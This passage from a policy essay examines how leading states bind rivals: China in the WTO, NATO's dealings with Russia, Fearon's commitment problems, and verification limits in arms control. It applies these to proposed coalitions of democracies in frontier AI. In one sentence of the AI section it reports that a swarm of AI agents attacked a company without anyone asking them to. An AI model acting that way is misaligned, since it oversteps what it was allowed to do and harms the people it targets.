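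Critics think earlier containment would have given the United States a two-decade head start. Johnston answers that it might have produced a poorer but much more hostile China, outside the non-proliferation rules and willing to help Iran and North Korea build nuclear weapons. Nobody can settle this, but containment would also have needed allies. European and Japanese companies wanted Chinese customers in the 1990s, and their governments had resisted strict controls on trade with the Soviet bloc, a far greater threat than China was then.

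### The settlement over Germany

Russia's experience after 1989 was different, because the Western allies gave it seats and consultation but never terms for joining their main institutions.

In 1990 the Soviet Union still had about 340,000 troops in East Germany and legal rights there as a victor of 1945, so German unification needed its consent. The treaty of September 1990 capped German forces at 370,000 and confirmed that Germany would have no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Soviet troops would leave by the end of 1994, and NATO would station no foreign troops or nuclear weapons in the former East Germany. West Germany also promised about 12 billion marks in aid and an interest-free loan of 3 billion.

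Gorbachev had long opposed letting a united Germany belong to NATO, but he came to accept it. Ikenberry thinks NATO itself helped to win him over, because a Germany tied into Western institutions worried him less than an independent one. Lascurettes counts the episode as exclusion. According to Tsygankov (2021), *World Orders and the Politics of Exclusion*, he argues that the Americans turned Gorbachev's own words about freedom of choice against him, since a country free to choose could choose NATO. The two accounts are compatible, because NATO benefited the Soviet Union by restraining Germany but gave it no place in the alliance.

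Secretary of State James Baker had also suggested to Gorbachev in February 1990 that NATO would not move "one inch" east if a united Germany stayed in the alliance. The treaty did not mention countries beyond Germany. Russians and Americans still argue about whether Baker made a promise.

### A hearing in NATO and a seat in the G8

By 1997 NATO was preparing to admit countries that had belonged to the Soviet bloc. To make this easier for Russia to accept, it signed the NATO-Russia Founding Act with President Boris Yeltsin that May. The act created a Permanent Joint Council for regular consultation and, where both sides agreed, joint decisions. It also stated that neither side had a veto over the other. NATO declared that it had no intention of placing nuclear weapons in the new member states and that, in the conditions of the time, it would not permanently station substantial combat forces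 there.

Western officials could argue that Russia had a real voice. Russian soldiers served alongside NATO troops in Bosnia and later Kosovo. In 2002 a new NATO-Russia Council gave Russia a seat equal to each ally's in work on subjects such as terrorism. NATO also kept large combat units out of its new member states for many years. On this account, Russia gave up its voice by invading its neighbours.

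Many Russians thought NATO was only consulting them. In the first council, the allies usually agreed on a position before they met the Russians. Six weeks after signing the Founding Act, NATO invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join. In March 1999 it began bombing Yugoslavia over Russian objections and without the Security Council's approval, and Russia walked out of its council with NATO for months. Tsygankov writes that the West tried to control Russian policy in the former Soviet region and never considered Russia for NATO or the European Union. American officials said Russia could in principle join NATO, but the alliance never drew up terms.

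Russia could make its case at NATO's Bucharest summit in April 2008, but it had no veto and needed a member to act for it. President George W. Bush wanted to put Ukraine and Georgia on a formal path to membership. Germany and France blocked this, partly because they feared Russia's reaction, and they could do so because NATO needs every member's consent. The allies then declared that both countries would join one day, which Russia had also opposed. Russia thus had a regular hearing and some influence on side issues, but little influence on the decisions it cared about most.

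Russia's seat among the leading industrial democracies mattered even less. The G7, an annual meeting of their leaders, became the G8 when Russia joined fully in 1998, though the finance ministers often still met as seven. The other leaders suspended Russia in March 2014 after it seized Crimea. Because the group has no treaty, budget or binding votes, Russia lost little besides prestige. Membership in the WTO, which Russia had joined in 2012 after nineteen years of negotiation, did not restrain it either.

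Nobody offered Russia admission on fixed terms in matters of security, so its break with the West is weak evidence against that approach. The break is better evidence that consultation alone does not bind a state that wants control over its neighbours.

### Terms that weaken as the rival grows

China did receive fixed terms, but they became harder to enforce as it grew. Its economy went from about an eighth of the size of the American economy in 2001 to about three-quarters in 2021. A leading state has the most to offer a rival that is poor and badly needs its markets and approval, so it can demand terms that the rival would later refuse. But membership helps the rival grow, and growth makes it less dependent on any one partner.

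Some of the special WTO terms expired on fixed dates, regardless of what China did. The yearly reviews ended in 2011, the safeguard against import surges expired in 2013, and part of the special rule on dumping expired in 2016. The United States and the European Union continued to disregard Chinese prices in many cases. China complained to the WTO, but it suspended its case against the European Union in 2019 and let it lapse. deLisle and Goldstein (2021) observe in *After Engagement* that China under Xi Jinping also grew more assertive in institutions it had earlier joined without challenging them.

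As China grew, more of its people worked for export, so it had more to lose by leaving the order, though punishing it also became more harmful to everyone else. Around 2015, China gave up its rare-earth quotas after losing a lawsuit. But in April 2025, after Trump announced steep new tariffs, it began to require licences to export several rare earths, citing national security. Some foreign carmakers had to stop production for lack of parts. In a truce that autumn, the United States lowered some of its tariffs and China suspended its newest controls.

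Ikenberry's remedy was to make the rules firm before power shifted and to rely on the combined power of the democracies. This works only if the democracies act together and the leader keeps following rules that increasingly help its rival. The American tariffs of 2018 suggest that the leader may lose patience with those rules before its rival does.

The members could instead tie each benefit to the rival's conduct and lift special restrictions only when it meets a standard. China's entry terms did this in part, because each member would have had to drop the special dumping rules early for any industry that China proved, under that member's law, to be operating under market conditions. Stricter conditions might have kept more leverage, but a rival that expects to grow can refuse them and wait for a better offer. Proposals to start an AI coalition among democracies and widen it later face the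 same choice.

Waiting was harder for Russia in the 1990s, when its economy was collapsing and it needed Western loans. Yeltsin called NATO's expansion a mistake even as he signed the Founding Act. The order's leading state can get the most from a rival when the rival is weak, but the rival's agreement is then a poor guide to what it will tolerate later, because it may resent the terms once it recovers.

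## Why a peer rival is harder to bind than an ally

A rival already as strong as the leading state can refuse terms that Russia accepted in the 1990s or China in 2001. Whether anything could offset that ability depends on what makes binding possible, and the four views disagree about this. They variously stress a wide power gap (or the dependence that trade can create in its place), open government, a shared danger, and verification.

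### A worked example

Suppose a leading state is deciding whether to share a technology with a partner. If the partner keeps the agreement, the leader gains G compared with going alone. If the partner defects, for example by using the technology against the leader, the leader loses L. The leader's trust, q, is the probability it assigns to the partner keeping the agreement. The leader's expected gain from sharing is qG − (1 − q)L, so sharing is worthwhile only if q is greater than L/(G + L). The numbers below are hypothetical.

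| Partner | G | L | Trust the leader needs (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Peer rival | 4 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Peer rival, with a grave shared danger | 36 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Peer rival, with inspection | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |

An ally that cheats does limited harm, because it is not preparing to fight the leader. A rival could use the same technology to change the balance of power, so L is six times as large as for an ally. A danger that the two states can reduce only by working together raises G. Inspection lowers L, because a leader that discovers cheating early has time to respond. Shared danger seems to help more than inspection here only because it raises G ninefold. If it only doubled G, to 8, the leader would still need a q of 0.6.

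The partner receives a payoff of B if the leader keeps the bargain, D if the leader uses the bargain to dominate it, and W if it refuses and resists. If p is its trust in the leader, meaning the probability it assigns to the leader keeping the bargain, it accepts when pB + (1 − p)D is at least W. If B is 10 and D is 0, an ally that would do badly by itself, with a W of 3, needs a p of at least 0.3, while a peer rival with a W of 7 needs at least 0.7. A rival's strength therefore makes both sides less willing to bargain, because the rival can refuse with less to fear and sharing with it is riskier for the leader.

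In this example, L and W depend on the power gap, and both are small when the partner is weak. The form of government affects q and p if open governments keep their promises better or are easier to read. If a technology might make a lead permanent, as some expect of advanced AI, both L and the harm of being dominated could be very large.

The example treats sharing as a single decision with fixed numbers. Real states can share a little at first and stop if the results are bad, which limits the loss and lets trust grow. The example also leaves out disagreement within each government and the reactions of other states, such as allies who would resent a deal with the rival.

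The conditions also affect one another. A shared danger probably lowers W as well as raising G, because a rival that refuses to cooperate must face the danger alone. Inspection reassures the leader but can make the rival less willing to sign, because a leader that breaks its word could use what inspectors learned to attack. If this lowers D from 0 to −5, the rival needs a p of 0.8 instead of 0.7.

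The most serious omission is time. The example assumes that both sides will be as strong after the agreement as they were before it.

### Promises that a shift in power undoes

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the American political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed why a shift in power can ruin an agreement that both sides want. Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, so there should almost always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. States may fail to reach it because each hides its real strength or resolve to get better terms. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can make it keep its word.

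Preventive war is an example, again with purely illustrative numbers. A rising state and a declining one are in dispute, and controlling everything they dispute is worth 1 a year. Each year counts for 90 per cent of the year before, so controlling it all forever is worth 10. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now but only a 30 per cent chance from next year on, and war would reduce its payoff by 1.

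If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus 1, which is 4. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most everything this year, worth 1. From next year, the rising state will leave it only what a war would then bring, 0.2 a year, which is worth 1.8 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.8, so the declining state attacks. A lasting division that gave it 0.45 a year would be worth 4.5 to it and 5.5 to the rising state, more than either could expect from war. But the rising state cannot credibly promise this division, because next year it will be able to take 0.8 a year.

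Under Fearon's general condition, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight of each year relative to the year before. A bigger expected shift in power makes war more likely, and a higher cost of war makes it less likely.

The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even though neither state is greedy and each knows the other's aims perfectly. Learning more about its rival's intentions would not solve the problem, and an open government in the rival state would not either, unless its institutions could stop later leaders from using their greater strength. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks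 such a promise would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He claims only that Germany's fear made it more willing to risk war, not that the fear caused the First World War by itself.

The problem gets worse when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some small islands that he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. A leading state that shares an important technology with a rival takes a similar risk, since the rival will be stronger the next time they bargain. Fearon adds that such transfers lead to war only if even the smallest practical one sharply changes the military odds. If states can divide the transfer into small steps, they can adjust as they go.

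Fearon also describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to an open gunfight. Repeated dealings usually help people cooperate because a cheat can expect punishment next time, but here the victim does not live to punish anyone. Fearon doubts that many wars start exactly like this. He thinks a large first-strike advantage more often raises the risk of war by leaving fewer peaceful settlements that would hold. Powell (2006) argues that all of Fearon's commitment problems come from the same basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to superintelligent AI and sees a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

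Power shifts among allies too, but West Germany and Japan still relied on the United States for their defence as they grew richer. A peer rival's growth gives it more power to use against the leader.

Fearon suggests that a rising state may avoid attack by limiting or giving away some of the sources of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory sometimes let its neighbours gain too for this reason. This resembles strategic restraint, but the state has to limit its actual power, because a promise about how it will use that power would not hold. The restraint also has to come from the rising state, which may not be the leader.

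### Inspection that exposes too much

Agreements to limit weapons avoid part of Fearon's problem. If each side can see the other start to cheat, it can respond before the balance of power has changed much. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states do not make such agreements more often because inspection thorough enough to detect cheating may also reveal too much else.

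In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, one state may secretly build weapons and another wants to stop it. If the first state opens itself to inspection, the second is more likely to notice new weapons, but it may also learn where the first state's defences are weak. Inspection must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. When no level of inspection meets both requirements, the two states cannot make a deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

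The model implies that agreement is difficult because inspectors see more than forbidden weapons. If they saw only those, two states could always reach an agreement, however tempted one of them was to cheat, because the other would know about any cheating at once and would be no worse off militarily than without a deal. Whether they trusted each other and how they were governed would not matter.

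Coe and Vaynman illustrate this with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors. The places they most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of an agency that hid weapons work and guarded him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. In recorded meetings, he and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his obstruction as proof that he had weapons. They had other reasons to distrust him, since he did intend to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Iraq was far too weak to be a peer rival, but a peer rival would have even more military secrets to protect.

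The great powers faced a similar difficulty between the world wars. They agreed to limit large warships in 1922 and again in 1930 without any inspection, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Armies and air forces were harder to check, because a country can call up trained civilians and turn its aircraft factories over to military production. Checking them would have required inspectors, which Britain would not accept. The head of its navy ministry worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers did not even want France to see how little Britain had, because France was counting on Britain's promise to help it against Germany. The trade-off can arise between friends too, though a friend is less likely to use the information in a war.

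Careful design can sometimes ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead relied on narrower checks, including a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of a permitted one.

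The three settings that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the arms races were important, but not that the trade-off caused all of that spending. Their best evidence is what officials wrote and said in private about the risks of inspection. Less of this evidence comes from the Soviet side, and a government that wants to keep building weapons can use the need for secrecy as an excuse.

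They expect three things to make agreements easier: outside inspectors who report only whether a state is complying, better remote sensors, and open societies. Outside inspectors help only if both sides believe that neither has planted spies among them, and the Iraqi case makes that harder to believe. Open societies help because outsiders already know a lot about them, not because they are more likely to keep their promises. American openness gave the Soviet Union an advantage during the Cold War, because it could learn a good deal about the United States without inspectors while resisting letting any into its own territory.

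The model concerns limits on arming, however, and sharing a technology is riskier. A state that catches its partner breaking a limit can start building weapons again, but it cannot take back knowledge it has shared. Inspection is therefore better suited to reciprocal limits than to pooling technology.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

The trade-off is much worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that its severity depends on two features of the technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how widely armies and businesses use it. If it is widely used, inspectors checking one use will see many others, along with military and commercial secrets.

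Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies. Some changed over time, which gave 29 episodes in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 episodes, including long-range rockets from 1970. Fewest obstacles to agreement | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. Agreements avoid inspection or restrict it |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Narrow agreements, some with close inspection | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, and modern biotechnology and space technology. Almost no agreements |

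Nuclear plants show why the second feature matters. Inspectors must enter them to tell civilian work from military work, but the plants are usually separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear know-how, but they did not expect inspection to reveal much about their army. They also saw that inspection could reassure the Soviet government that West Germany was not building a bomb.

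In space, by contrast, it became harder to tell what a spacecraft was for. In the 1960s American intelligence could usually identify a Soviet satellite's purpose. By the 1970s, spacecraft could dock with one another, and a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. When the two governments discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and the Americans refused. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a complete ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites. Talks later in the decade also failed.

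The two studies disagree about why the United States and the Soviet Union could limit long-range missiles in 1972 after failing to agree on a freeze in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that missiles had looked much like civilian space rockets until the missiles went into underground silos while the space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Both changes probably helped. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, the way states build and deploy a technology can make limits on it easier to verify.

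Vaynman and Volpe's study has weaknesses. They did the classifying themselves, only five episodes fall into the worst group, and states sometimes fail to agree because they do not want limits. They try to separate such causes from the effect of technology, and they claim only that technology affects the chances of agreement when other things are equal.

They present their findings as relevant to AI policy, though AI is not one of the 24 technologies. They excluded technologies that merely improve weapons or form parts of them, and they note that most of these would be widely used and have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. Frontier AI seems to fit this description closely. A model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can help an army find flaws in an enemy's, and businesses and armed forces use such models for many other tasks. An inspector with access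 to a model could learn how its developer built it, as well as what it does for the armed forces.

By this reasoning, a general limit on military AI is in the same category as limits on cyber weapons, where states have agreed on almost nothing. But a treaty need not cover a whole technology. Nuclear inspectors, for example, concentrate on the material for bombs. An AI agreement would also need to count something narrow and visible, and the large data centres that hold the most compute are the obvious candidate.

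### Whether democracies keep their promises

In the worked example, the form of government matters mainly because it affects trust. If democracies keep their word more often than other states, a democratic partner should get a higher q. The best evidence comes from alliances, because a war shows whether members do what they promised.

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, compared what treaties required with what members did in wars between 1816 and 1944 that triggered alliance obligations. She found that members kept their commitments about 75 per cent of the time. Democracies were less likely than other states to break them, while major powers and states whose power or political institutions had changed since signing were more likely to. A peer rival is by definition a major power, so these results would be discouraging even if it were a democracy.

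In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) found that democracies were less reliable than other states at intervening to help their allies. Elections bring in leaders who did not make the original promise to an ally, and voters may not want to fight for it. Other researchers had judged democracies reliable because their alliances last longer. Gartzke and Gleditsch tested intervention instead because a long-lasting treaty may be a sign of weakness. States that already trust each other have less need of a formal alliance, so democracies may use one to support promises that would otherwise be doubtful.

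The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Leeds asked whether a state did what its treaty required, so a state that had promised only to stay neutral could meet her standard by doing nothing. Gartzke and Gleditsch looked for intervention. Democracies might therefore promise less and keep more of what they promise. If so, they would be better suited to an agreement with precise obligations than to a broad pledge of support.

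In *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, Gibler and Nieman found that democracies were no more reliable as allies than other kinds of government after accounting for how states develop. Their statistical model allows for two groups of states, one of which is never seriously tempted to break its alliances. In a later blog post about an article in *The Journal of Politics*, they attribute reliability to a state's strategic situation and its opportunities to back out. They also found that alliances made during conflicts were especially unreliable.

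All this evidence concerns promises to allies, so it doesn't show whether democracies keep agreements with rivals. Leeds's data also end before the United States built its postwar alliances. The statistics give little support to the claim that only open governments can bind one another, though it may be true for other reasons, such as the influence allies gain in Washington.

### Shared danger and the timing of agreement

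Shared danger has a better record at binding rivals. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union both feared that challenges to their joint dominance could upset the balance between them and lead to war, and that they used arms control to contain those challenges. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this argument well, since it mainly restricted other countries.

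But danger alone did not produce agreement. The American and Soviet governments knew in 1946 what an atomic war would mean, and the Baruch Plan still failed. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both, but a proposed missile freeze failed less than two years later, after the Americans asked for inspections that the Soviets rejected. The two governments agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when each could count the other's missiles from outside its territory. The danger gave them a reason to negotiate throughout this period, but their ability to check an agreement improved only near the end.

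By then the Soviet Union had also roughly caught up with the United States in long-range nuclear forces, which made a freeze more acceptable because it would no longer keep the Soviet Union in second place. This alternative explanation is hard to rule out for missiles, but it does not explain why the same two governments failed to ban anti-satellite weapons a few years later, when they were still roughly equal. Verification accounts for both results, and it helps explain why the naval powers of the 1920s limited battleships but not aircraft.

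Of the four conditions, the evidence therefore best supports verification that does not expose too much, at least for limits on particular weapons. It also suggests that such limits do not require a wide power gap, and that rough equality may help. But the states that agreed after 1945 to pool a technology or give other states a voice in their decisions mostly depended on the United States or on one another, and better inspection would not give a peer rival the same reason to agree.

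## A coalition of democracies in frontier AI

Most proposals for sharing frontier AI start with allies. In the best-known proposal, democracies would share advanced chips with one another and withhold them from China. The American government has also been recruiting partners to cooperate on the chip supply chain, though on looser terms.

### What Amodei and Anthropic propose

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain and gain a clear lead in the technology. The coalition would use that lead to build military superiority, and would offer AI's benefits to countries that supported its aims. He hoped the coalition's adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

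In June 2026 he turned this into a list of commitments in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would freely share chips and the machines that make them, and work together to deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI, spread AI's economic benefits and help each other through any job losses it causes. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home.

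The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards. Amodei wants to make joining steadily more attractive and staying out less so. Ideally every country would join, but if some never did, he thinks democracies would still be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them. The plan would exclude a rival at first, as Lascurettes would expect, but promise to admit it later, as the United States did with China and the WTO.

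Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He imagines a data centre with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. A country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If he is right, a leading country should share AI with a rival only when it is almost certain of the rival's good faith.

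Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) added a plan to slow down. He published it in September, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
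- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would face legal obstacles and need government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can and with due attention to verification.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* described the last step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". China would therefore be negotiating about safety with governments still trying to keep it behind in AI.

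Anthropic defends that combination in *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules. In the other, the loopholes stay open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. *2028* argues that a large lead would also improve the prospects for safety talks with China, and that a close race would press companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly.

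Anthropic has a commercial interest in much of this, because Chinese companies sell cheap competitors to its models and tighter controls would hold those companies back. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic filed a draft for a public share offering in early June, the same month as the coalition essay. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and has been telling investors about a $30 trillion market.

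This does not refute the proposals, which also include mandatory tests that could block Anthropic's own releases. Companies with other interests have reached other conclusions. *Tug-of-War*, from the newsletter AI Central, reports that Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, joined Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity in July in defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic's interest is still a good reason to look closely at its figures for the American lead.

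### A large lead in chips and a small one in models

The lead is very large when measured by chip production. Anthropic cites a projection, based on company plans, that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that if the United States strengthened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers two companies' output and the second depends on a policy the government may not adopt.

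The lead in models is much smaller. In May 2026 Anthropic described it as "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. The research group Epoch AI had estimated in January that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to leaks. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. Chinese companies have also reportedly trained models in South-East Asian data centres, using chips they could not legally import. They could do this because American law controls the sale of chips but not their remote use. They have also used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and trained their own models on them, a practice known as distillation. If these leaks are the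 main reason China has kept up, closing them could widen the lead to the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's better scenario.

Chinese researchers may also have learned to do more with each chip. Anthropic replies that finding better methods takes compute too, because researchers have to run many experiments. That is plausible, but a lag of several months fits either explanation. If efficiency matters more than leaks, tighter enforcement would delay Chinese companies less than Anthropic expects. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have stayed fairly close throughout.

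The size of the lead also limits how much American companies could slow down. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. A lead of several months is too short for a year's delay, so either the controls would first have to widen the lead or China would have to slow down as well. Coordination among democracies may therefore depend on the agreement with China that Amodei lists last.

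### A joint project that the United States would run

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes that allies build frontier AI together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024, posted online July 2025) describes four institutions. Governments would regulate large training runs at home. An international agency, modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear plants, would check their rules. Under a separate agreement, only countries with certified rules could import the best chips. Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models in a joint project.

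Eligibility under the chip agreement would depend on how a country regulates AI, so a rival could in principle qualify, but the joint project would be for allies only. Belfield considers joint development with China "neither feasible nor desirable", because AI has far more military value than fusion research or the space station and the risk of theft is high.

He bases the plan on the F-35 fighter programme. Several allies helped pay for the aircraft, and how much each contributed affected how much technology it received, which contracts it could bid for and how early it got access. In the AI version, the computers would probably be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Participating countries could use the finished model remotely or let licensed bodies run a copy in their own countries.

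Belfield gives the American government several reasons to include allies. The computers for a single frontier model might cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Allies also control things the project would need, such as the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines and the Taiwanese company TSMC's factories. He thinks a project watched by several governments would be less likely to take reckless risks. It might also frighten an adversary less, because the United States would struggle to recruit allies and companies secretly for a surprise attack.

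He thinks the United States would probably notify or consult its allies and then decide, rather than hold a vote, because a consensus rule could cause deadlock and a majority could overrule the Americans. The allies would still have what he calls "voice" and "exit", meaning they could object and could always withdraw.

How much leverage an ally gains by threatening to withdraw depends on what it could do after leaving. Belfield imagines a project without the United States, using Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and French, Canadian and Scandinavian energy. He doubts that this alternative would be very credible, because the East Asian countries rely on American protection against China. An ally that left would also lose access to the joint models, and the computers would stay on American soil. France could leave NATO's command in 1966 partly because it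 had its own nuclear weapons, but few allies have a frontier AI company to fall back on.

Belfield's chip agreement could bind the United States more tightly by using chips that start a large training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. Belfield presents this as a way to make diverted chips useless and compares it to giving each party a veto. If the joint project's own computers used these chips, an ally could stop an American training run, which is more control than any ally has over American forces in NATO. This would also contradict Belfield's expectation that the American government would make the final decisions.

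### Pax Silica and its Chinese counterpart

The coalition that the United States has begun to build is much looser than either proposal. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with seven signatories, to secure supplies of the minerals, energy, chips and factories that AI needs. By July 2026, 23 countries and the European Union had signed. Members include Japan, South Korea, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands, but also Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which are not democracies. Members seem to have been chosen more for what they can supply, such as Kazakhstan's critical minerals, than for how they are governed.

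Members take on few duties. A Reuters report in The Indian Express, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, describes the framework as non-binding. The framework gives members access to shared investment opportunities, and the United States hopes to steer them towards joint projects and export controls. In June, a wider group of 35 governments signed an AI Opportunity Statement expressing a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States.

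In July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, launched a competing body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. It deals with standards, regulation and help for countries that want to build their own expertise. AI Central points out that Pax Silica deals with physical supplies, so a country could join both without formally contradicting itself. By August, only Kazakhstan was known to have done so.

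American officials wanted to rule this out. That month Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments. It urged them to "choose deliberately" and warned that Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter did not name China, but countries that also joined the Chinese body would lose their place in the American one. An unnamed American official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while supporting a competing Chinese vision (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*).

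Reuters could not determine when the United States planned to send the letter or whether officials would change it first, and the State Department declined to comment. It remains unclear whether the letter was sent, so any response from partners is unknown. A person familiar with the American position told reporters that most Pax Silica countries had declined to back China's organisation. This is an American account, and those countries may have had their own reasons for declining.

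The letter would have made Pax Silica more exclusive without making it more binding on the United States. Members would have given up the freedom to join a Chinese organisation, while the United States would have threatened to withdraw benefits it was already offering.

### Cutting off allies along with everyone else

In June 2026 the United States showed that it could still act freely towards its partners. According to AI Central, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order cited national security but did not specify the danger. Anthropic complied, and the restriction lasted about eighteen days.

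Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, later defended the order in an interview for Seth's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead* (2026). He said the government wanted to prevent cyberattacks on American infrastructure and "the critical infrastructure of our allies", and that it had worked out how to release the models safely.

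The danger was real, because models of this kind can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack, but defenders need them too. Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. An allied company that lost access to the newer models could no longer use them to find weaknesses in its own software before an attacker did.

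The order was still in force when Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June. Ten new partners joined around the Washington summit late that month, so the United States was recruiting countries to its AI group while barring their citizens from some of the best American models. The group's non-binding framework gave them no right to be consulted. Congress had similarly cut Britain off from nuclear information in 1946, but that break lasted twelve years, while the 2026 order lasted less than three weeks. Complaints from allies and Anthropic's lost business may have helped to shorten it, or officials may simply have finished their review.

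AI Central also links the order to a rise in the use of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, the Chinese share among American firms rose from about 11 per cent before February to over 30 per cent in a typical week, with a peak of 46 per cent. But this rise is measured from four months before the order, and Chinese models were 60 to 90 per cent cheaper than the best American ones, so price could explain most of it. The clearest case is Lindy, a start-up that moved all its traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek during the ban. If many foreign customers decide that access to American models is unreliable, the United States will have weakened the dependence that makes its coalition attractive.

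### Whether the leader would be bound

A coalition can deny chips to outsiders and restrict which other groups its members may join without constraining its leader. Even CoCom gave each ally a veto over the export lists. The three AI arrangements differ in how much they would require of the United States.

| | What the United States gives up | Members' voice | What it loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
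| Amodei's coalition | The freedom to ration chips among members; some uses of AI at home | No procedure specified | Assured access to partners' chips and machines |
| Belfield's partnership | Sole control of access to the joint models; some secrecy | Consultation without a vote | Allies' money, expertise and supplies |
| Pax Silica | Nothing binding | Summits and informal contacts | Some cooperation on minerals and chips |

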